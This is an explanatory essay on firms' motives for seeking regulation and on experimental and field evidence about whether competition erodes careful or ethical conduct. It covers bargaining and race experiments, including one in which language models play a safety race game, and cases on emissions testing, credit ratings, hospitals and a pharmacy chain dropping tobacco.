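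Firms that have not yet entered the market are easier to exclude, because they have no investments for the rule to destroy and so will spend less to fight it. Keeping them out helps the established firms just as much, so Salop and colleagues call it a "better buy". In a speech, *Regulation in High-Tech Markets*, Joshua Wright (2015), then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, advised general scepticism towards rules that favour established firms over a disruptive newcomer, because the newcomer's interests are usually closer to those of consumers. His argument is persuasive when the newcomer has a better product, but much less so when the newcomer is cheaper because outsiders bear some of the harm it causes.

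The same reasoning applies to environmental rules. In *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, Maloney and McCormick (1982) argue that pollution limits may transfer wealth between firms in the same industry, as well as from polluters to the public.

### Avoiding a stricter law

A firm that expects some regulation may try to get the mildest version, even before there is any bill. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model firms that restrain themselves just enough to make a political campaign not worth its cost. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a strict pollution law would be worth 10 to local residents, but campaigning for it would cost them 4. If the firms do nothing, the residents campaign and end up 6 better off. If the firms voluntarily make cuts worth 6 to the residents, the law would add only 4, which is no more than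 the campaign would cost, so the residents have no reason to campaign. They are as well off as they would have been after campaigning for the law, and the firms avoid the rest of the clean-up.

The paper also reports that firms cut their toxic releases when membership of conservation groups, its measure of the threat of regulation, grew. That fits the model, though places where more people join such groups may also have customers and employees who care more about pollution. Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists, argues in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003) that such voluntary action is unlikely to harm the public, because campaigners can later use the resources they have saved.

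Like voluntary cuts, a weak law can head off stricter rules, and it is harder to undo. Legislators may regard the issue as settled, and in a federal country the law may include a preemption clause, which bars states from making or keeping their own rules on the subject. Suppose a firm sees an even chance of a state law that would cost it 30, so its expected cost is 15. A national law that costs it 8 and preempts the state law saves it 7 on average. Without preemption, the firm pays 8 and still faces the risk of the state law. The firm may well support the bill if it includes the preemption clause and oppose it otherwise.

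Firms also have reason to prefer one national rule to fifty state rules, which are expensive to follow and may conflict. Yandle notes in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that environmental groups, too, found it easier to lobby for one federal law than to lobby in fifty state capitals. He adds that American industry had another reason to welcome federal pollution statutes, because they replaced common law, under which somewhat unpredictable judges had sometimes shut polluters down.

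### Restoring trust after an accident

Outsiders often cannot tell which firms in a trade are careful, so an accident at one firm reduces trust in all of them. Suppose an accident at any of ten firms reduces sales at all ten. The most careful firm can reduce its own accidents, but most of its risk comes from the other nine. It therefore has reason to want a law, even if the law requires nothing new of it. Government inspection also gives the public information about safety from outside the industry.

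An industry may first try to supply the assurance itself. After the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, a trade association's survey found that Americans trusted chemical companies about as little as tobacco and nuclear power companies. The association responded with a compulsory code for its members, called Responsible Care. Lyon says in Regulation that the code was meant both to regain trust and to head off government intervention. A firm that is already careful may also gain from a law in the way the large firm did, because its careless rivals have more to change.

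### Bootleggers and Baptists

When Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, he found that some companies were afraid he would get rid of the expensive rules he had expected them to fight. He explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with a story about laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut for the day. The Baptists supply a public reason for the law, and the bootleggers help pay for the political effort behind it.

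The two groups agree only in part. Baptists might also want to ban drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers would oppose that because they want fewer sellers and just as many drinkers. Yandle therefore looks for the self-interested party's influence in the details of a regulation. He is suspicious of exemptions for existing plants, stricter standards for new ones, and rules that require a particular technology instead of setting a target and letting each firm choose how to meet it. He adds that bootleggers can rely on Baptists to monitor enforcement.

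The same firm can also make both the moral and the self-interested case. Yandle uses the phrase bootleggers "in Baptist costumes" for companies and trade groups that made environmental arguments for policies they profited from. A firm that stands to gain may still believe its moral argument, though Yandle's phrase implies that the argument is a disguise. A master potter who wanted the Factory Act for both moral and self-interested reasons was both a Baptist and a bootlegger.

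Yandle jokes that once people know the theory, they see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. This makes the theory weak as a test, because almost any law that changes costs will profit somebody. Finding a party that gains does not show that it caused the law or that the law is bad.

### Whose advice a regulator can use

A regulator that knows less than the firms must decide whose advice to believe. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, model this problem for innovations whose harm would be hard to reverse, such as nuclear power or advanced AI. An established firm earns a known profit from the existing technology. If the regulator approves the new one, every firm brings out a product of random quality, and the firm with the best product takes the whole market. The firms know in advance how good each product will be, but the regulator does not. The regulator wants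 the best product to be good, whoever makes it, and suffers an extra loss if even that product falls below a safe standard.

Newcomers earn nothing under the existing technology, so a newcomer that expects to win recommends approval even if its product is harmful, and the regulator learns little from that recommendation. The established firm has something to lose, so its recommendation to approve is believable. But it recommends approval only if its own product would be the best and would earn more than the old one. The chance that the established firm has the best product is one in two with one newcomer and one in ten with nine.

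With more competitors, the best product is therefore likely to be better, but the regulator is less likely to hear about it from a firm it can believe. If the regulator's main concern is avoiding harm, the chance of approval falls towards zero as the number of firms grows. Callander and Li suggest several partial remedies, including a delay before competitors may enter, which makes the established firm more willing to reveal a good innovation.

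The model offers an explanation other than bribery or capture for how established firms succeed in blocking new technologies. When an established firm asks a regulator to hold back an innovation, it may know that the innovation is dangerous or that a rival would win with it. The regulator hears the same advice either way. This result depends on firms being unable to prove what they say. Callander and Li exclude cases in which firms have hard evidence, small trials can settle the question, or liability for damage already restrains the firms. They also set aside outcomes in which all the firms tell the truth, arguing that firms with nothing to gain from lobbying would stay silent.

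### Checks on a firm's motives

Observable facts about a request for regulation make some motives more likely than others. None is conclusive, partly because a firm can have several motives at once. Even proof of self-interest would not settle whether the law is good, because one rule can benefit both consumers and a group of producers, as Salop and colleagues point out.

A firm that adopted a limit before any law required it could evidently bear it, and may have believed in it. But a firm can also adopt a limit early to help bring about a law that hurts its rivals. Lyon's example is DuPont, which volunteered to stop making ozone-depleting chemicals when it led in the substitutes. Once one company has acted, regulators can see that the change is affordable, which may persuade them more than lobbying would. Denicolo (2008) reports ample evidence that firms often go beyond the law shortly before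 it becomes stricter. Innes and Sam (2008) add that firms may cut pollution voluntarily to avoid boycotts or future liability. A firm that asks for a limit it has not adopted may be insincere, or it may be in the prisoner's dilemma it describes.

If a voluntary agreement failed because members cheated or large rivals stayed out, that is good evidence that firms need enforcement. But firms can also design an agreement badly, or abandon it early, and then cite its failure as a reason for regulation. Other firms may never try one because they correctly expect rivals to refuse, or because competition law forbids it.

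Support from small rivals is evidence against the suspicion that a law will drive them out of the market. But they may be asking for an exemption, and the firms most at risk may not exist yet. Opposition from small firms is just as ambiguous, because they may object to the cost of compliance or to giving up a harmful practice that keeps them in business.

It is easier to establish who bears a law's costs than why a firm supports it. If the law cannot raise rivals' costs enough to benefit the firm, we can rule out that motive, though this does not prove that the firm has a public-spirited one. Finding that the law does burden rivals is weaker evidence of the firm's motive. Inspections and safety tests usually have some fixed cost, so even a law that every firm wants for good reasons may burden the smallest firms most.

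A firm that wants enforceable promises should back inspectors, penalties and access to its own records. If it asks for a law with none of these, it looks more like it is trying to avoid a stricter one. Support for strong enforcement is weaker evidence of a firm's motives, because a firm that can comply cheaply gains when inspectors pursue its rivals.

Finally, a firm's proposal may displace a stricter rule, through a preemption clause or by appearing when a tougher bill is about to pass. The timing may be innocent, since firms pay attention to a subject when legislators do. The stricter rule may also be badly drafted, or impossible to follow alongside another state's. It helps to ask whether the firm would still support its proposal if states could add to it, but few firms will answer that until a legislature offers them such a bill.

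## Laboratory experiments on markets and races

Firms that want a law usually claim, whatever their motive, that competition makes firms behave worse than they otherwise would. Observing a firm cannot settle whether this is true, because nobody sees what the same firm would have done without rivals. In the laboratory, researchers can randomly assign some volunteers to compete and compare them with volunteers who do not.

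### Ten euros or a mouse

Armin Falk and Nora Szech published the best-known experiment of this kind in *Science* in 2013. Participants in Bonn chose between money and the life of a mouse. The instructions, which Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013) quotes in translation, described a healthy young animal with about two years to live. The choice was real, because the mice were surplus animals that research laboratories would otherwise have killed, and Falk and Szech bought and looked after the ones that participants saved.

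In an experiment by Falk and Szech, some participants decided alone, and only once, whether to take €10 and let a mouse die. Others were paired as buyer and seller and bargained for ten rounds over how to divide €20. If they agreed on a division, they kept the money and the mouse died; otherwise it lived. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46 per cent took the €10. Of the 36 sellers, 72 per cent were willing to accept €10 or less at least once. Falk and Szech concluded that market interaction lowers moral values.

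But the people who decided alone had one chance to take the money, whereas the sellers had ten and were counted if they took it even once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, therefore varied the setting and the number of rounds separately. In their experiment, 404 students in Zurich chose between up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves and a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's operation in India. Of 62 other students asked how most people would judge taking the money, 61 expected disapproval. The table gives the share of the 404 students who would take 10 francs or less in at least one round.

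| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a pair | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Falk and Szech in effect compared the top left figure with the bottom right one, and the gap is nearly the same in Zurich as in Bonn. But when the number of rounds is equal, bargaining makes no difference over one round and no statistically significant difference over ten.

Repetition raises the share partly because the researchers classify each student by the lowest price over ten rounds. If they use the median price instead, the share is about 57 per cent in both settings, which is still above the figure for a single round. More than half of the students who decided alone ten times changed their price at least once. Of all those who decided alone ten times, 42 per cent would take 10 francs or less in their strictest round, and nearly 90 per cent would in their laxest.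 They may have treated a generous choice in one round as a licence for a selfish one in another. By analogy, a firm that must decide whether to hold back with each new product also has many chances to give way, but the experiment did not test this.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

In both bargaining games, a person who refused to trade saved the mouse or paid for the operation. A master potter who refused to work children long hours could not be sure of sparing them, because a neighbour might employ them instead. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper by Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir, tested whether people use that possibility as an excuse. It reports that participants did not use the excuse when a social norm treated the selfish act as immoral. Where no such norm existed, they were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could do so instead.

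Bartling and Özdemir (2023) claimed less when they published the study in a journal, writing that the data were "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse. Their caution seems justified, since other researchers have seen moral restraint disappear from an experimental market where the excuse was available, even though participants agreed with a norm against it. If norms do offer some protection, the excuse should do the most damage with new practices, because people have not yet formed norms about them.

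Sellers may also have customers who will pay them to behave well. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a market in which making a product the cheaper way harmed a third party and making it the more expensive way did not. In Switzerland, many sellers and buyers kept choosing the harmless product, which sold at a higher price. This behaviour mostly persisted when the researchers added competing sellers or gave buyers less information. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, lists one successful replication, from 2019. In the 2019 experiment, whether a harm was concentrated or spread thinly made only a slight difference to how willing people were to avoid it.

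The higher price is a reward like the profit that moved to the careful firm in the two-firm example, and it shows that such a reward can exist among strangers in a laboratory. The experiment doesn't rule out that markets erode moral values. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir cite it as evidence that they may, and participants' choices differed widely between countries.

### Forty-five designs for one question

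These experiments disagree partly because each research team chose its own version of competition and moral behaviour. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, measured how much such choices matter. They invited teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and ran 45 of the designs at the same time in January 2022. They randomly assigned 18,123 paid volunteers, recruited through the website Prolific, to a design and to its competitive or non-competitive version.

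In one experiment, people solved puzzles for five minutes, reported their own scores and earned 10p for each correct answer they claimed. Those in competition earned another 70p if they claimed more than a randomly chosen opponent. The researchers measured how much people exaggerated. In another experiment, people moved sliders on a screen, in some cases for a £10 prize that went to the best performer out of 25, and then decided how much of 50p to give to charity.

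Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by 0.085 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.022 to 0.147). If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor behaves worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 times in 100. Of the 45 designs, eight suggested on their own that competition does harm, two suggested that it does good, and 35 showed no clear effect. The half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly gave no good evidence of an average effect.

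The results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that any one of the 45 designs could plausibly give an effect from −0.48 to 0.31. By a standard conversion, the gap Falk and Szech found is about −0.6, which is outside that range and seven times the average effect. Their market had only 36 sellers, so chance may have contributed. The same conversion gives roughly −0.14 for the Zurich students over ten rounds and almost exactly zero over one, both within the range. The mouse experiment therefore can't support a general claim that competition corrupts people.

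Competition still appears to do harm in some designs. If the true effects of different designs follow a bell curve, about a quarter of designs would have an effect of −0.2 or worse, and three in ten would have a positive one. The 26 designs in which behaviour affected the chance of winning gave no clearly different results from the rest, although one would expect the worst effects where bad behaviour helps people to win, as a risky practice does for a firm. With so few designs in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

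The potters expected to lose business if they acted on their scruples. They never claimed that competition had weakened those scruples, so their account is compatible with competition having a small average effect on people's scruples.

### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when being careful slows them down. They recruited participants through Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company competing with one other to develop a technology. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe company earned 2.4 and the safe one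 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and companies that tied shared the prize. Only a company that won or tied could then suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the proportion of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

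The first four rows below give expected earnings over nine rounds, calculated from these rules, for companies that never change their choice. The last row gives the share of participants' choices that were unsafe from the second round onwards.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 each | 59 each | 59 each |
| One unsafe: the unsafe company | 109 | 49 | 12 |
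| One unsafe: the safe company | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both unsafe | 61 each | 27 each | 7 each |
| Participants' unsafe choices | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does, and two unsafe companies do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, these four rows describe an assurance game. But participants could switch between rounds, and a single unsafe round is enough to beat a rival that is always safe. Even at a 90 per cent maximum, a company that chooses Unsafe in one of nine rounds has only a 10 per cent chance of a setback and can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe. That may be why more than half of all choices were unsafe, even though the risks in the game seem heavily penalised.

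Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that people would act more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but they did not. A participant's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe choices either. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after the early results surprised them. Its higher figure is hard to interpret because the three groups played at different times and drew on different populations. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and only 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. After adjustment for nationality and other traits, the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

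Participants tended to match their rivals. A rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 2.4, enough to raise an even chance to about 70 per cent. In a second analysis, which allows for some pairs being consistently riskier than others, the estimate is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from risk-takers who happened to be paired together. To the extent that the imitation is real, it also encourages restraint, since a company that plays safe makes its rival more likely to play safe next.

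The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support. After a round in which both companies had been safe, the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead. This result is statistically significant only when the analysis also accounts for each player's first move. When a player had just been unsafe against a safe rival, a longer lead was associated with slightly more risk-taking. The experiment also did not assign positions at random, and people who like the unsafe option tend to get ahead by using it. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they acknowledge that the patterns do not establish cause and effect.

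### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a group that included both of those researchers published *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026). They gave the rules to seven large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and had each model play both companies. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 per cent of the time.

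A model could match people on one measure and differ on another. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54 per cent of the time, almost as often as people did. But the rival's last move, which was by far the best predictor of people's choices, did little to predict the model's choices. The rival's last move was also the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's choices, but that model chose Unsafe much less often overall.

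Each AI model's play was also more uniform than people's. A computer analysis sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Opus 5 almost always chose the unsafe option at the lowest maximum risk and almost never at the highest, while people's choices changed far less with the risk. The researchers' theoretical model predicts a contrast similar to Opus 5's if successful strategies spread quickly, with 99 per cent unsafe choices at 10 per cent risk and 2 per cent at 90. But it also predicts 98 per cent unsafe choices at the middle level, where Opus 5 must have chosen safely most of the time, given its overall unsafe rate of 33 per cent.

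The models were very sensitive to instructions. When the prompt described a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Such results therefore don't show how willing a model is to take risks in general.

The researchers also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time in these races, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. The races are a poor test of Armstrong and colleagues' model, which predicts less care as the number of teams grows when nobody knows any team's capability, because adding companies also changed the payoffs in each round. When GPT-5-nano had no instructions about risk, it chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when in last place.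 With a risk-seeking executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when in last place (50 per cent). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal occurs because companies that take more risks are more likely to be in the lead.

A model can also produce a plausible series of moves without understanding the game. The researchers asked another model, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 685 questions about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and expected earnings only 17 per cent of the time. Larger models may well do better, but behaving like people would still not show that a model had reasoned as they do.

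### From volunteers to companies

The 45 designs isolated the effect of competition by assigning people at random to compete or not. The race experiments could not isolate it, because every player had a rival. They provide some evidence of how people and language models behave in a race, but they do not show how much more careful the same players would have been without a rival. Adding a group of players who develop the technology alone, under the same risk rule, would help to measure that difference.

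The stakes were also small. Participants competed for a £2 prize in a session of about 20 minutes, and a player who chose Unsafe risked only their own bonus, whereas an AI company that skips a safety test may risk other people's lives. Participants were anonymous and played only one race, so they could not benefit later from a reputation for care. They had no staff who might resign, no board to answer to, and no investors who might replace them for falling behind. Some of these pressures would encourage restraint and others would discourage it, so the laboratory results may overstate or understate the effect of competition on a company.

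Players in the race also could not talk to each other, sign an agreement or vote for a penalty on unsafe choices. The potters argued that a law was needed because an agreement would fail, and neither race experiment tests that claim. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that future versions include monitoring, binding commitments and a coordinated slowdown. If players could also choose between a voluntary pledge and an enforced rule, researchers could see whether those who ask for the rule were willing to keep the pledge.

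## How real firms behave under competition, and when they limit themselves

Economists cannot randomly assign firms to face more or less competition, so they compare how firms with more rivals and firms with fewer act in markets where the difference has little to do with how well the firms behave.

### Emissions tests in New York

Cars in New York State have to pass an emissions test, which private garages, petrol stations and dealers carry out under licence. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so they cannot undercut each other. But a business that fails a car may lose the customer to a competitor, along with years of repair work. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same business the next year.

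Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million of these tests, from 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and compared pass rates after allowing for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the year and the area. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 93 per cent of cars pass anyway, this means that roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed because of the extra rival. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

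Bennett and colleagues used a quirk in the rules to rule out the possibility that stations in crowded districts simply test cleaner cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets several "readiness indicators", which stay unset until the owner has driven the car for a while. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators unset, and newer cars with only one, so older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. An extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 points but did not change the rate for newer cars, which fits cheating but not cleaner cars. Extra rivals also made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch stations.

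Another of the paper's checks is weaker than it looks. It covers 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university, and so had no customers to lose. Pass rates at these stations did not rise with the number of stations nearby, which Bennett and colleagues take as evidence that competition caused the rise elsewhere. But the paper's estimates imply that pass rates at these stations were about 0.8 percentage points lower for each extra station nearby. Competition cannot explain that, so areas with many stations probably differ in some way that the analysis does not account for.

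The paper also describes new stations as leading a race to the bottom. Each extra rival raised newcomers' pass rates about four times as much as those of established stations. But with no rivals nearby, a newcomer's pass rate was about one percentage point lower than an established station's. On these figures, newcomers were more lenient than established stations only where they had five or more rivals within two blocks, and the average station had 1.6 rivals that close.

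The same law already bound all these stations. In 2010 state officials carried out nearly 7,000 audits, at least one per station, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Yet earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, which Bennett and colleagues cite, estimated that 20 to 50 per cent of cars that should fail pass by fraud. Those studies covered an older test that was easier to cheat, but they suggest that competition adds a little to a much larger problem. A law that binds everyone does not end the pressure to cheat if officials seldom catch those who do.

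Carmakers may respond to competition similarly. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that used cars' actual emissions and the number of similar models on sale to link fiercer competition to more cheating.

### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

A credit rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to D. The borrower pays the agency, and investors use the rating for free. Many pension funds and insurers are allowed to hold only bonds rated "investment grade", so a borrower has good reason to want a high rating whether or not it is accurate.

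Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the credit rating business. Their competitor Fitch increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded to Fitch's growth between 1995 and 2006.

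Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), the older agencies rated firms 0.19 of a notch higher, as if about one firm in five had moved up a notch, for example from A− to A. The effect was stronger for firms with more debt, which gain more from a good rating. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time and allowed for changes in its accounts, the estimate fell to about one firm in nine and the statistical evidence weakened. For individual bonds, the estimate was one in 17.

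The ratings also became less informative. In one of the paper's calculations, firms rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. These ratios are based on fewer than 200 defaults, about 1 per cent of the observations.

Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. Investors may need ten years to find out that a rating was too generous. An agency that expects large profits over those ten years has a lot to lose from a bad reputation, but it has less to lose if it expects to share those profits with a newcomer. Similarly, firms in the repeated two-firm game have less reason to restrain themselves when the profits from continued restraint shrink but the gain from cheating today does not.

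However, Fitch chose where to expand, and may have picked industries whose ratings were about to rise anyway. Becker and Milbourn found that its growth was unrelated to an industry's profits or demand for debt. They also found that company accounts predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, so it had not simply moved into industries where default was hard to foresee. But when Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the same market in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, with further controls for hidden differences between industries, they found no sign that competition had inflated ratings. The evidence on governments' credit ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. It also reports that pressure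 from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings. The evidence that competition lowered standards is therefore much weaker for credit ratings than for emissions tests.

### When competition saved lives

English hospitals provide evidence on the other side. According to NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, before 2006 local public agencies in the National Health Service (NHS) bargained with hospitals over price and quantity, and doctors referred patients to whichever hospitals were available. A 2006 reform gave patients a choice of five hospitals and information about each one's quality and speed of care. It also set prices centrally, so a hospital could attract patients only by offering better service.

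In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) compared changes at hospitals that had potential rivals with changes at hospitals that had few. In an earlier version covering 162 hospitals, they reported that patients treated where competition was more feasible were less likely to die, went home sooner and cost the same to treat.

More competition did not always help the NHS. In the 1990s, the government encouraged hospitals to compete for contracts from the bodies that paid for care. *Competition and Quality*, by Burgess, Gossage and Propper, used deaths after heart attacks to measure quality during this period, and found that quality appeared to be worse where there was more competition. A plausible reason is that buyers could compare prices more easily than death rates, so hospitals won contracts by charging less.

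| | Whom the firm has to please | What that party can easily see | Who suffers from bad conduct | With more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York emissions tests | The car's owner | Whether the car passed | People who breathe the exhaust | More cars passed that should have failed |
| Corporate credit ratings | The borrower | How high the rating is | Investors | Higher and less informative ratings, though economists dispute this |
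| NHS hospitals, 1990s | Public buyers of care | Probably price more than quality | Patients | Apparently more deaths after heart attacks |
| NHS hospitals after 2006 | Patients | Published information on quality and waiting | The same patients | Fewer deaths |

Fixed prices alone do not explain why competition helped patients, because New York also fixed the price of emissions tests. When prices are fixed, firms compete on quality as their customers judge it, and patients want to survive while car owners want their cars to pass. Competition improved care when the people choosing the hospital would themselves suffer from bad treatment and had some way to recognise it.

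Research on share analysts supports the same conclusion. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which competition improved analysts' work. Investors who use analysts' recommendations pay for them, at least indirectly, and soon find out whether a short-term forecast was right.

### A pharmacy chain gives up tobacco

Studies of markets with more or fewer rivals don't show what happens to a firm that restrains itself without waiting for its rivals to do the same. CVS, a large American pharmacy chain, did this on 3 September 2014, when it stopped selling tobacco in its more than 7,800 shops. Tobacco had brought in about $2 billion in sales a year, according to Fortune (2015).

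CVS's chief medical officer argued that selling cigarettes where people buy medicines "renormalizes" them, the American Medical Association reported. The company also had a commercial reason, as it had just renamed itself CVS Health and was trying to provide health care as well as run shops.

When a national pharmacy chain stopped selling tobacco, it lost other sales too, because smokers who went elsewhere for cigarettes bought other things there. *What Happens When a Retailer Drops a Product Category?* (Goli and Chintagunta, 2021) does not name the chain, but only one major chain had given up tobacco. The study compared rival pharmacies near the chain's shops with rivals further away. For each 1 per cent rise in cigarette sales at the nearby rivals, their sales of everything except tobacco rose by 0.04 per cent. A rival that sold a quarter more cigarettes would therefore have sold about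 1 per cent more of its other goods. Non-smokers began to visit the chain more often, which is the kind of reward for care that a race to the top requires, but their extra visits did not make up for the loss of smokers. A press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher, *Banning Unhealthy Products in Plea for Public Health Has Financial Downfalls* (2021), puts the loss from dropping tobacco at up to 4 per cent of a retailer's gross sales.

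Pharmacies lost other business in much the same way in Massachusetts towns where the law made them stop selling tobacco. The argument that a law spares firms the cost of acting alone can still hold, because a ban that applies only to pharmacies, or only within one town, leaves smokers with plenty of other shops.

### What smokers did next

CVS stopped selling tobacco, citing health, so it also matters whether smokers bought fewer cigarettes or just bought them elsewhere. The most detailed study is *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)* (Polinski, Howell and colleagues, 2017). CVS paid for it, all six researchers worked for the company at the time, and several held its shares.

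Researchers followed 8,952 households that recorded their shopping for a market research firm. Over the next year, 31 per cent of those that had bought cigarettes only at CVS stopped buying them for at least six months, against 19 per cent of those that had never bought them there. The CVS-only households were richer and had bought fewer cigarettes, at 13 packs in three months compared with 30, and light buyers stop more easily. They stopped at 2.4 times the rate of the other households before adjustment for such differences and 1.4 times after it, with a plausible range of 1.06 to 1.81 for the adjusted figure.

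A comparison with the previous year suggests that the withdrawal made some households stop buying cigarettes. In the previous year, 17 per cent of CVS-only households stopped between autumn and late winter, compared with 27 per cent after the withdrawal. Among all other buyers, 12 per cent stopped in each year. But each year's sample included only about 100 CVS-only households.

Most households in the panel that bought cigarettes at CVS also bought them elsewhere (453, compared with 185 that bought only at CVS). Judging by average purchases, those 453 households bought about three quarters of the packs CVS sold to the panel. After CVS stopped selling cigarettes, they were no more likely to stop buying them than households that had never bought cigarettes at CVS. Some may have cut down, which this part of the study did not measure, but much of CVS's cigarette trade probably moved to other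 shops.

Polinski and colleagues also compared 13 states where CVS had at least 15 per cent of the market with the only three in their data where it had no shops. They estimated that smokers in the 13 states bought 95 million fewer packs over eight months, a reduction of 1 per cent, or about five packs per smoker. This estimate is fragile because it is based on a gradual decline after September 2014 and excludes an estimated jump of half a pack per smoker per month when CVS stopped selling cigarettes, which was not statistically significant. If the jump was real, it would cancel about four of the five packs. Chicago Booth Review's *Should Drug Stores Be in the Tobacco Business?*, which summarises Goli and Chintagunta's research, reports little evidence that such decisions change smokers' overall behaviour.

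About 79 per cent of American pharmacies still sold tobacco in 2015, and no other major chain had followed CVS in giving it up by the time of Truth Initiative's *Tobacco & Pharmacies* (2019). Walgreens, Walmart and Rite Aid all still sold it. The medical journal AJMC reported that CVS's earnings rose despite the lost sales, thanks to a separate business that manages prescription benefits. That is a reason to doubt that no firm can ever afford to act alone, but it does not show that giving up tobacco was profitable. A company that sold little besides tobacco could not have done the same.

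### An industry code without inspectors

Firms that don't want to act alone can try self-regulation before they ask for a law. The American chemical industry did so with Responsible Care, the compulsory code it adopted after the Bhopal disaster. In the early years, however, the trade association neither sent outside inspectors to check on members nor expelled those that ignored the code.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the pollution records of chemical firms that had joined Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary code, with those of firms that had not, and found that members were improving no faster. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that members' plants polluted more than similar plants owned by non-members. A firm could benefit from the code's reputation without paying for cleaner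 plants, and customers and neighbours could not easily tell whether it had made the improvements.

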